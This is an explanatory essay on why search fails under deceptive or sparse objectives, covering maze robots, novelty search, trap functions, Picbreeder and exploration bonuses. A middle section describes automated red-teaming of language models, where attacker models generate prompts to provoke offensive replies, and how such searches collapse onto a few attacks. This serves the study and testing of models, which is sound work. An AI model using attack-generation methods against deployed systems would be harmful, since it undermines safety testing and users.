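# Deceptive Objectives, Novelty Search, and Detachment and Derailment in Hard Exploration

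## What search, objectives and exploration mean

In computing, search means trying out candidate solutions to a problem, measuring how good each one is, and using the measurements to choose what to try next. Engineers use it when nobody knows how to write down a solution directly, for example to get a robot to walk or to find inputs that make an AI system misbehave. Search often fails, and researchers disagree about why.

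### A robot in a dead end

Much of this literature uses the same small example, a simulated robot in a maze. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) gave the robot a fixed amount of time to drive to a goal. The robot has no map. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall, four register the direction of the goal, and a small neural network turns the readings into steering and speed. The robot's score is f = b − d, where d is its distance to the goal when time runs out and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. This score can be misleading because the maze has dead ends that pass close to the goal, and a robot that drives into one and stays there still scores well.

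The program in this example searches for a neural network that can drive the robot to the goal, not for a route on a map. Its *search space* is the set of all the networks it could try. The *objective function* is the formula that gives each network a score, and the program tries to find networks with higher scores.

Hill climbing is the simplest search of this kind. It changes one connection in a network slightly, runs the robot again, and keeps the change if the score went up. Suppose b is 300 and the robot ends up in a dead end, 20 units from the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, so it scores 280. To do better it would have to back out and go round, but a network that has learned only to back out might finish 120 units away and score 180. Hill climbing rejects that network. If every other small change also lowers the score, the current network is a *local optimum*, a candidate that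 beats all its near neighbours although better ones exist further away. The rejected network was a stepping stone, an intermediate result from which search could have gone on to reach the goal, whatever its own score.

Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, call the maze a metaphor for search, in which walls stand for barriers and dead ends for local optima. The metaphor is a little loose, since a tiny change to a network can send the robot somewhere quite different, but it makes barriers and local optima visible, which they are not in most search spaces.

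An evolutionary algorithm works on many candidates at once, starting from a random population. Each candidate has a genome, a list of numbers that specifies it. Here, the genome specifies the connections of the candidate's network. The program tests every candidate and gives it a score, called its fitness. Candidates with high fitness become parents. The program mixes their genomes, adds small random changes called mutations, and tests the offspring as the next generation. A population has a better chance than a single hill climber, because some of its members may be far from the dead end. But selection still depends on fitness, so the robots that back out of the dead end tend to leave no offspring. Woolley and Stanley note that evolution driven by closeness to the goal often ends up in a dead end.

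### Reward that is missing and reward that misleads

Reinforcement learning approaches such problems one step at a time. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) defines the standard terms. At each step, the environment is in some *state*, and the agent, the program that learns, picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions, either one fixed action for each state or a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is a single run from a start to an end point, and the sum of the rewards along it is the *return*, G = R₀ + R₁ + … + R_T. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return. In the maze, evolution uses one score for the whole run, whereas a reinforcement learner could receive a reward at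 every step.

An agent learns only from what it experiences, so it has to explore, which means trying actions that look worse than its current best guess. In the simplest method, ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it rates highest, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

This works well when rewards are common but badly when they are *sparse*, meaning that the agent almost never gets any. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. An agent choosing at random among four moves hits on a particular sequence of twenty about once in a trillion tries. Until it does, every policy it tests earns zero, so it has no direction in which to improve.

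*Deceptive* reward, by contrast, gives the agent plenty of signal, but following it leads the agent away from the goal, as the distance score does in the maze. A task can have both sparse and deceptive reward. Another Atari game, Pitfall, has 32 positive rewards scattered over 255 rooms, and many ordinary actions lose the player a few points. Ecoffet and colleagues report that reinforcement learners without special help with exploration learn to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. Their other example is a rescue robot with two sensible orders, to find survivors and to avoid damage to itself. Survivors are few, so the reward for finding them is sparse. Early on, moving around brings damage much more often than it brings survivors, so the order to avoid damage leads the robot to stay put. Problems with sparse reward, deceptive reward, or both are usually called *hard exploration*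 problems.

Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Taken literally, this also covers sparse problems, where the score is flat. They also describe deception more narrowly, as an objective function that actively points the wrong way. The narrower sense is more useful because the two problems need different remedies. An agent with sparse reward needs something else to follow until it finds some reward, while an agent with deceptive reward has to ignore or outweigh the misleading signal it already has. Deception in this sense is a property of a score and is unrelated to whether an AI system is honest.

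### Paying an agent to be curious

The common remedy for sparse reward is *intrinsic motivation*: the learning program pays the agent extra reward for reaching states that are new or surprising to it. In its simplest form this is a count bonus,

r⁺(s) = β / √N(s),

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, and β sets how much curiosity weighs against the ordinary reward. The first visit pays β, the fourth pays half of that, and the hundredth a tenth.

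The square root comes from statistics. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) explains that an agent's uncertainty about what an action does shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus is largest where the agent knows least and shrinks at the same rate as its uncertainty. Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that no method whose bonus stays below β/N can guarantee near-optimal learning, because the agent explores too little. Over 10,000 visits, the bonuses for a state total roughly 200β under the square-root rule and roughly 10β under 1/N.

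Counting breaks down where states hardly ever repeat. In a video game nearly every screen differs by a few pixels from every earlier one, so N is zero almost everywhere and tells the agent nothing. Bellemare and colleagues put a *pseudo-count* in its place. They use a model that assigns a probability to each screen, and compare p, the probability before the model learns from a new sighting of that screen, with p′, the probability just after. The pseudo-count is

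p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p).

If one sighting raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the screen was nearly new, and the formula gives a count of about 1. If it raises the probability only to 0.0101, the model had little left to learn, and the count is about 99. They also proved that if a model never lowers a screen's probability after seeing it, the information gained from that screen is at most one divided by its pseudo-count. The proof connects counting visits with rewarding surprise, which had developed as separate ideas.

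### Searching for failures

The same methods can be used to look for faults in a system. A *failure search* has a generator that produces attempts, a target system that responds to them, a judge that decides whether a response is a failure, and a record of what the search has found.

Engineers who test cars and aircraft were doing this before language models made it common. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form, in which an adversary chooses a series of disturbances x, a simulator computes the outcome f(x), and the search looks for an x whose outcome violates a safety property. For example, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Random disturbances are an inefficient way to find rare violations, so engineers usually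 have the search minimize a measure such as the smallest distance between the aircraft. That measure is an objective function, and it can have dead ends like any other.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of search to chatbots. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. In one variant, earlier results guided the search, because questions that had drawn offensive replies were more likely to be used as examples in the prompt for the next batch.

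Anthropic released a more elaborate tool, Petri, in October 2025. Researchers write short seed instructions about what to look for. An auditor model then holds whole conversations with the target, using simulated users and tools, and a judge model scores the transcripts for traits such as sycophancy. By Petri's third version, Anthropic had used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and had handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

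Failure searches are prone to *exploitation collapse*, in which they narrow onto a few easy kinds of failure and find them again and again. Perez and colleagues ran into this early. Before they trained their question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, it wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew such a reply. After they trained it by reinforcement learning, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the model had found a question about being invisible that worked and kept repeating it.

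*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to training, during which the attacking model overfits to its reward and repeats nearly identical successes. Methods built to resist this can still "collapse to a few easy-to-find modes", according to *Active Attacks* (2025). Outside language models, searches for individual failures in autonomous systems also tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes OpenAI's automated attacker, still lists avoiding collapse to one style of attack among the attacker's design requirements.

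Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing. An attacking model wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava computed the average distance between the eight, using a standard method that represents texts as points in space. After 24 updates that rewarded only success, the average distance had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained model's in all three runs, while success against a fixed defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs the distance first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so a shorter test could have missed the collapse. Distance between texts is only a proxy for difference between failures, since an attacker could reword one trick many ways and look varied.

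Exploitation collapse resembles the robot stuck in its dead end, except that a collapsed failure search does reach its goal, thousands of times. The testers wanted different kinds of failures, but the score did not count how many kinds the search found.

### Where the explanations part ways

Lehman and Stanley argue that if a score misdirects the search, a cleverer way of maximising it won't fix the problem, so they changed what the search rewards. Their method, novelty search, ignores the objective and rewards only behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. In their hardest enclosed maze, it did far better than search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

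*First return, then explore* (2020) attributes failed exploration mainly to memory. It argues that algorithms lose track of promising places they have already visited (detachment), or that their own random actions keep them from getting back there (derailment). A program that remembered those places and could reliably return to them might escape a dead end even when guided by a poor score. The two explanations don't come from opposing groups, since Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote *Go-Explore*, where the argument about memory first appeared.

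Both proposals require deciding when two results count as the same. Novelty search needs a measure of difference, and Lehman and Stanley warn that the choice of measure biases the search in its own way. A memory of visited places needs a rule for what makes a place. Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) show in *#Exploration* that this rule can greatly affect an agent's score. They gave agents the count bonus in several Atari games and varied only how the program sorted screens into states. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents scored zero when the program sorted by raw pixels, the same as with no bonus, and 238 points when it used a coarse hand-made summary of the screen. In Solaris, they scored 1,201 with the hand-made summary, less than half the 2,758 they scored with no bonus, and 4,467 with a summary learned by a neural network.

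## The case that ambitious objectives mislead search

Lehman and Stanley use a Chinese finger trap to explain why they distrust objective functions. The trap is a woven tube that grips one finger at each end and tightens when the wearer pulls. To escape, the wearer must push both fingers further in. If a program scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers, pushing them together would lower the score, so a search that kept only improvements would reject the only move that works.

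The toy example needs only one move of this kind, but an ambitious goal may need many. Close to a goal, a candidate that resembles a solution is usually a few changes away from being one. Far from the goal, useful intermediate results may not resemble a solution at all, so they score badly and selection removes them, along with anything that could have developed from them. The more ambitious the goal, the less likely its stepping stones are to score well, and trying to raise the score can keep a search from reaching the goal.

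Engineers had long known about dead ends, and Lehman and Stanley review the existing remedies. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score, and other methods protect unusual candidates from competition. These can get a search out of one dead end, but if dead ends are everywhere, it soon runs into another. Another remedy trains candidates on a series of increasingly difficult tasks. That can work, but the designer must already know the stepping stones, which are unknown for an ambitious goal.

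None of this is a theorem. Plenty of stepping stones do look like the goal, and only experiments can tell how often they don't.

### Two meanings of deception

The word "deception" had a narrower meaning when it entered this field. Mitchell's *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* traces the term to David Goldberg, who introduced it in 1987. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm whose genomes are usually strings of ones and zeros. Its users hope that short patterns with good average scores will combine into good whole strings. Goldberg called a problem deceptive when these patterns combine into a bad string instead. In a *fully* deceptive problem, every pattern shorter than the whole string favours the wrong answer.

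Lehman and Stanley define deception more loosely, as the failure of a reasonable algorithm in a reasonable time. This looks circular, because if "deceptive" only means that search fails, deception can't explain the failure. They argue that no measure of difficulty can be perfect, because in general the only way to learn how an algorithm will do on a problem is to run it. That is a fair defence of using the word as a label, but it doesn't show that deception causes search to fail.

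Deception can explain a search's failure only if it can be checked separately from that failure. Describing deception as a score that actively points the wrong way makes this possible. Jones and Forrest's *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* proposes measuring how closely candidates' scores track their distance from the best solution. If scores tend to rise with distance, the objective function is misleading whether or not anyone has run a search. This measurement requires knowing the best solution, so for an ambitious goal that nobody has reached, deception in this sense can be suspected but not measured.

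### A five-bit trap

A trap function illustrates both definitions. The candidates are strings of five bits. The string 11111 scores 5, and every other string scores 4 minus its number of 1s. So 00000 scores 4, each of the first four 1s added lowers the score by a point, and the fifth raises it from 0 to 5.

Fixing some of the bits and averaging over all the ways to fill in the rest gives the average score of a pattern:

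| Bits fixed | Average score if they are all ones | Average score if they are all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.375 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

Zeros score higher in every comparison except the last, so the trap is fully deceptive. It also meets the conditions that *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) sets out for functions of this type. One condition is that the runner-up and its neighbours must together outscore the optimum and its neighbours, and here 4 + 3 exceeds 5 + 0. Across all 32 strings, the score also tends to rise with distance from 11111. The correlation is about +0.59, whereas a perfect guide would give −1.

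Mitchell describes steepest-ascent hill climbing, which tries flipping each bit and makes whichever flip raises the score most. When no flip helps, it records the string and starts a new climb from a random one. On this problem, the best flip from any of the five strings with four ones leads to the optimum, 11111. From three ones or fewer, adding a one lowers the score, so the climber removes ones until it reaches 00000, where no flip helps. A single climb therefore reaches the optimum from 6 of the 32 possible starts, or 18.75%.

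With ten such blocks in a row and their scores added together, a climb succeeds only if all ten start in the right place. The chance of that is (6/32)¹⁰, or about 1 in 19 million. A climber that chose randomly among improving flips would do worse, because from four ones it has only a one-in-five chance of picking the right flip. Its chance of solving all ten blocks is about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

How much this matters depends on what the search is for. A climber that fails on all ten blocks still scores 40 out of 50, so the trap does little harm if the user would be happy with 40. Mitchell cites Kenneth De Jong's view that genetic algorithms are built to collect a good payoff, and that searching for cleverly hidden peaks is rarely worth the risk. But a robot that has to get out of a maze gains nothing by only getting close to the exit.

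John Grefenstette went further and argued in 1993 that deception in Goldberg's sense is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem hard. As Mitchell explains, Goldberg's definition uses averages over all possible strings, but a genetic algorithm evaluates only the strings in its population, and selection soon makes those unrepresentative. In one of Grefenstette's examples, strings starting with 0 average 1 and strings starting with 1 average ½, so the first bit looks misleading. But strings starting with 111 score about 2. Once the population contains a few of these, they multiply until they make up nearly all of its strings starting with 1, so the low average over all possible such strings does not mislead the search.

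Mitchell also reports trouble on a function built to be easy. She and her colleagues had a genetic algorithm search strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks, with 8 points for each block made up entirely of ones. Each completed block was a stepping stone that raised the score. The genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string. Steepest ascent never found it within 256,000, because one flip rarely completes a block and the method restarts from a random string whenever no flip raises the score. A third program, which flipped random bits and kept any change that didn't lower the score, needed only 6,179.

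All three had the same objective function, so the objective can't be the whole explanation for the failures. This is a problem for Lehman and Stanley, who tend to attribute failure to the objective when the algorithm is reasonable, because steepest ascent looked reasonable too. Grefenstette's examples are weaker evidence against their narrower claim. Jones and Forrest report that their measure, which is based on where the score leads rather than on the averages of patterns, correctly separates easy deceptive problems from hard non-deceptive ones. So there is good reason to drop Goldberg's definition as a test of difficulty, but much less reason to doubt that a score which rises away from the goal is a bad guide.

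### Breeding pictures without a target

A trap function proves only that someone can construct a misleading score. The best-known evidence that such scores also arise unintentionally comes from a website. *Picbreeder*, by Secretan, Beato and colleagues, describes an online community whose members evolved images, shared them, and continued evolving each other's. A small neural network draws each image by converting each pixel's position and distance from the centre into a shade of grey or a colour. Users pick the ones they like most from 15 images, and the program breeds the next 15 from those. *The Picbreeder Experiment*, by Stanley, reports that after seven years more than 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 images.

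The images people bred included a recognisable butterfly, a car and a skull. The skull took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who picked them weren't trying to make a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when evolution aims for a particular image. They chose six Picbreeder images as targets and ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm on each, with a formula in place of the human user. The formula scored each image by how closely the brightness of its pixels, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, matched the target's. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population of 150 instead of 15. A run succeeded if its best image scored above 0.75 out of 1. In the table, the size of a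 network is its number of functions and connections.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Original size | Successful runs | Average generations when successful | Average size when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 6 and 5 | 14 of 20 | 3,774 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 7 and 7 | 11 of 20 | 3,500 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 10 and 16 | 1 of 20 | 4,840 | 18 and 24 |
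| Warp | 5 | 9 and 12 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 25 and 75 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Skull | 74 | 23 and 57 | 0 of 20 | – | – |

A full run tested 4.5 million images. The skull's direct line of descent on Picbreeder involved about 1,100.

Woolley and Stanley had checked whether the formula was simply bad at comparing pictures. When they fixed the wiring of the simplest network and evolved only its five connection weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which suggests the formula was not at fault. They also argue that a better formula would make things worse. The original eye looked nothing like an eye for about its first seven generations, and a program that measured resemblance more accurately would reject such ancestors more firmly.

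That's a good answer to the complaint about the formula, but the experiment has two other weaknesses. One is that it changed two things at once, by giving the program a target and removing the person who chose the images. People know what faces and eyes look like, so they may notice promising images that a formula misses. Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, lean towards this reading themselves, writing that the earlier result suggests people are "uniquely adept at identifying promising stepping stones". When they let people steer a novelty search in the deceptive maze, it found solutions three to four times faster than novelty search alone. So part of Picbreeder's success may be due to its users' ability to spot promising images rather than to the lack of a target.

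The other weakness is that the targets were chosen in hindsight, from images that users had already found and liked. Some of the thousands of lineages were bound to end in something striking, and reproducing one particular image is far harder than producing any striking image. Woolley and Stanley accept that a human user would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder should be judged by its whole output, which continued to include interesting pictures, and that nature never evolved the same organism twice either. That's reasonable, but it changes the question. The experiment is evidence that resemblance to a skull is a poor guide to breeding one, but not that someone who needs a skull should stop looking for it.

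The failures also don't closely match how ambitious the targets were. The warp image evolved in five generations on Picbreeder and has a smaller network than the eye image, yet every attempt to evolve it again failed.

### The same skull from a different search

Fourteen years later, a different kind of search did reach the skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), including Lehman and Stanley, rearranged the skull's network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and used stochastic gradient descent to train it to draw the skull. This method, which underlies most modern AI, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then changes all the weights slightly in those directions. The resulting image looked the same as the original.

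So the skull can be reached with a fixed target. In 2011, one evolutionary algorithm using one score failed to reach it. But gradient descent had help. It failed on the network's original wiring, and the layered version on which it succeeded had a structure derived from a network that Picbreeder's users had already found.

The study's main finding is that the two networks differ internally. Each network's inputs are positions in a flat image, so Kumar and colleagues could draw every neuron's response as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers, and different neurons deal with the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's responses are a patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer. The researchers then varied the weights one at a time. Changing some of the bred network's weights opened the mouth or made the skull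 wink, while changing any of the trained network's weights produced meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images showed the same contrast.

They call the trained network's condition a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as the symmetry of a face, several times in disconnected pieces. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. They attribute this to the order in which features develop. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between generations 20 and 36, well before they looked like a face, and later generations inherited that symmetry. A network trained directly on the finished picture can improve its score by matching each half separately. There were signs of this in the 2011 experiment, where even the successful runs produced networks much larger than the originals.

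Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, had already studied the orderly internal structure of Picbreeder networks. In some networks, the size of an apple and the angle of its stem vary separately. The cause of this order is less certain. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with tiny networks and grows them, which may favour simple organising principles. People also like symmetry and tend to pick it. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the lack of a target matters more than the algorithm, citing the oversized networks of 2011. But those runs also had no human users, so neither study separates the effect of having no target from the effect of users' taste.

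Whether large language models have the same problem is more speculative. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese in all three attempts. GPT-4 got both right. The newer model may have learned a single way of adding, or it may just have seen enough examples to hide the fracture, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Outsiders can check one prediction of the hypothesis, which is that fracture should do the most harm where training data are thin, at the edge of human knowledge, and should show up there as clumsiness with new material.

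### What fixed objectives have achieved

Stanley and Lehman's 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extends the argument beyond algorithms. As Kumar and colleagues restate it, natural evolution, science and Picbreeder all succeed by collecting interesting discoveries without a final goal, and the stepping stones to major inventions often came from people who were not aiming for those inventions. Woolley and Stanley cite photosynthesis, bird flight and the human brain as examples of things that arose without being set as goals.

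Histories like these have a worse hindsight problem than Picbreeder, which at least kept records of its lineages; the history of technology has no comparable records. These histories start from a success and work backwards, and almost any path looks unplanned in retrospect. Historians rarely write about aimless tinkering that led nowhere. To find out whether aimlessness helps, someone would have to compare how often aimless and directed efforts produce something valuable.

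Systems trained on fixed objectives have done very well. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word, and developers usually train it further on tasks with scores. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on October 6, 2026. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and the three withdrawn preprints had a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. People had set these ambitious goals in advance, and the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. This is hard to reconcile with the book's broad claim. It also counts against the prediction of clumsiness at the edge of knowledge,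 where open problems are.

Defenders of the stepping-stone argument can reply that human data had already supplied the stepping stones. Mathematical writing records centuries of work, much of it by people who weren't thinking of the problems it later helped to solve, and a model trained on that writing starts from that work. The skull experiment fits this reply, since gradient descent could optimize directly for the skull only because Picbreeder's users had already found it. Kumar and colleagues themselves compare the bred network to a human brain and the trained copy to a language model that imitates it.

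The reply probably explains a good deal, but if human data had supplied the whole route, the model should reach only what people had nearly reached already. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, from the same day, doesn't seem to fit that pattern. The conjecture concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. So at least one stepping stone seems to have turned up during a search for a fixed target. A defender could insist that the construction must recombine old ideas, but the same could be said of most human discoveries, so the reply would no longer distinguish the model's discoveries from human ones.

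The mathematics results are easier to reconcile with the narrower argument about scores. The program that tried to evolve the skull compared every intermediate image with the skull and discarded the ones that looked wrong. A person who gives a model an open problem sets a goal but doesn't grade each line of the attempt by its resemblance to the theorem, so the model can spend pages on something that looks irrelevant. Grading intermediate steps by their closeness to the goal is what misleads the search in the finger trap and the five-bit trap, and a fixed goal doesn't require it.

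Games allow a test without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, with the result of each game as its reward, and it beat the strongest programs of its day. Its objective stayed the same, but because its opponent was always about as good as it was, even a small improvement could win it more games and so be rewarded. Lehman and Stanley discuss similar contests among evolving programs and grant that some have been impressive successes. Others settled into mediocre play or cycled through strategies that each beat the last without any overall improvement.

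## How novelty search works and what its first experiments found

Like self-play, novelty search scores candidates relative to one another, but it scores them by how much their behaviour differs. Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008) and gave a fuller account in 2011.

It needs only a small change to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm: a high score now means that the candidate did something unusual.

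### Scoring a robot by how unusual it is

In the maze, the program repeats five steps:

1. Run a new network in the robot until time runs out.
2. Record the robot's behaviour descriptor, the few measurements by which the program compares it with other robots. Here they are the two coordinates of the place where it stopped.
3. Find the k robots that stopped closest to that place, looking in both the current population and an archive of past robots. The average distance to them is the new robot's novelty score.
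4. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the robot's descriptor to the archive.
5. Breed new networks from those with the highest novelty scores.

The formula for step 3 is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where x is the new robot's descriptor and μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley call ρ the *sparseness* at x, because it is high where few robots have stopped.

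Suppose earlier robots stopped at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5), and k is 2. A new robot stops at (1,1). Its two nearest neighbours, (1,0) and (0,1), are each 1 unit away, so it scores 1.0. Another robot stops at (6,5). Its nearest neighbour, (5,5), is also 1 unit away, but the next nearest, (1,0), is about 7.07 units away, so it scores (1 + 7.07)/2, or about 4.0. With a threshold of 2, only the robot at (6,5) enters the archive. If k were 1, both robots would score 1.0, so the score wouldn't distinguish a crowded area from a nearly empty one.

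The reward for reaching a place falls once the archive contains a robot that stopped there. If a later robot also stops at (6,5), its nearest neighbours are the archived robot, 0 units away, and the one at (5,5), 1 unit away, so it scores only 0.5. An ordinary objective function would give the two robots that stopped at (6,5) the same score.

Lehman and Stanley set k to 15. In their 2008 version, the archive threshold starts at 3.0. It falls by 5% if 2,500 robots go by without one entering the archive, and rises by 20% if more than four enter in that time. Each robot also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of entering regardless of its score.

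Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between plain and squared distance. The 2008 paper uses plain distance between stopping places, but in 2011 Lehman and Stanley describe the distance as squared. The maze results are identical in both papers, so one description is presumably a mistake. Squaring can change which robot scores higher. A robot with neighbours 3 and 3 units away scores higher than one with neighbours 1 and 4.5 units away on plain distance, but lower on squared distance.

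The program still checks whether each robot has reached the goal, so that it can stop when one does. The robot's sensors also register the goal's direction, so a network can use the goal as a landmark.

### Why this isn't random or exhaustive search

Novelty search ignores the goal, but it has a limited range of behaviours to explore in the maze because the walls and the time limit restrict where a robot can stop. Countless different networks drive the robot into the same corner, and novelty search treats them all as one behaviour. The program therefore has to cover only the floor of the maze. An exhaustive search would have to try every possible network, and there is no end of them because evolution can always add another connection.

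Novelty search breeds from robots that stopped in rarely visited places, and some of their offspring happen to go further. It can't target an empty part of the floor directly, because it has no way to determine which network would get there. The archive discourages the population from returning to places it has already visited, which a random search could do indefinitely.

Lehman and Stanley give another reason for optimism, based on how they evolve the networks. They use NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. Simple networks tend to produce simple behaviours, such as driving until the robot hits a wall. Once the population has found several ways of doing that, a robot has to avoid the first wall to do anything new. The search therefore moves roughly from simple behaviours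 to complex ones, so it should find a simple solution, if one exists, before it explores many complex behaviours that don't solve the task.

This argument is strongest where there are few behaviours to find. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley suggested evolving a checkers player against a fixed world-class opponent. Early candidates would always lose, so rewarding wins would give no guidance. Novelty search could reward losing in new ways until a win was the only new result left. But there are vastly more ways to lose at checkers than places to reach in a small maze, so the search could keep finding new losses for longer than would be practical to run it.

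*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* suggests that novelty search first pushes candidates into new areas and then, once it has covered the whole space, keeps moving them back through explored ones, because some areas are always less crowded than others. In the paper's experiments, the search kept producing evolvable candidates, meaning ones whose offspring readily behave in new ways, long after it had reached the limits of the space.

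### Results in the maze

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on two enclosed maps. On the medium map, a robot that weaves part of the way along the correct route can score higher than one that ends in a dead end. On the hard map, the search has to pass through robots with much lower scores before it finds one that reaches the goal.

NEAT ran 40 times on each map with each of three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by closeness to the goal, and at random. All other settings were the same. Each run tested up to 250,000 robots, equivalent to 1,000 generations of 250, and succeeded if a robot stopped within five units of the goal.

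| How the program chose parents | Medium map, runs solved | Medium map, average robots tested | Hard map, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the hard map, novelty search tested 35,109 robots on average in the runs that succeeded. Later in the 2011 paper, Lehman and Stanley report four hard-map successes for closeness to the goal, not three, but this doesn't change the conclusion. Individual runs on the medium map varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20,447 robots for novelty and 48,705 for closeness to the goal, so the threefold advantage holds on average but not in every pair of runs.

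The random runs are the most informative part of the experiment because they show how much the distance score helped. On the medium map, every run that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded, compared with only about half of the random runs. On the hard map, rewarding closeness worked no better than random selection. The score was therefore useless there, but the success rates can't show that it was actively misleading, because with only three or four successes in 40 runs there was little room to do worse than random selection. The places where the robots stopped are better evidence that it was. In typical runs that rewarded closeness to the goal, they piled up in the dead ends, while under novelty search they spread out much more evenly.

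The experiment also weakens the usual explanation that a population gets stuck because its members become too alike. NEAT already protects variety by dividing networks into species according to their structure and reducing competition between species. That didn't keep the search from getting stuck on the hard map, because networks with very different structures can steer robots into the same dead end. Novelty search instead rewards variety in what the robots do.

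Lehman and Stanley built the hard map to be deceptive, though, so it is a demonstration and doesn't show how common such problems are.

### Repeating the maze experiment

In 2009, Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in *Novelty-based Multiobjectivization*, using a different evolutionary algorithm that started from randomly wired networks and did nothing to preserve genetic variety. According to Lehman and Stanley, rewarding novelty alone still produced solutions fastest. Mouret also found that comparing each robot with both the population and the archive worked better than comparing it with the archive alone.

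Mouret's replication matters because it removed two features of NEAT that might have explained the original success. Lehman and Stanley had considered it somewhat important to start from simple networks, but Mouret's networks didn't start simple.

*Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2015) tested the method more systematically, varying k from 1 to 199 in six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for every setting. Lehman and Stanley's choice of k = 15 was either the best value or statistically indistinguishable from the best for every type of archive.

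Gomes and colleagues found that filling the archive with randomly picked robots led to more successes, and more even coverage of the mazes, than using a threshold to admit the most novel ones. With no archive and k set to 5, the success rate wasn't significantly different from the best rate with an archive. They also found that, after tuning, a plain genetic algorithm that adjusted the 232 connection weights of a fixed network did as well as NEAT.

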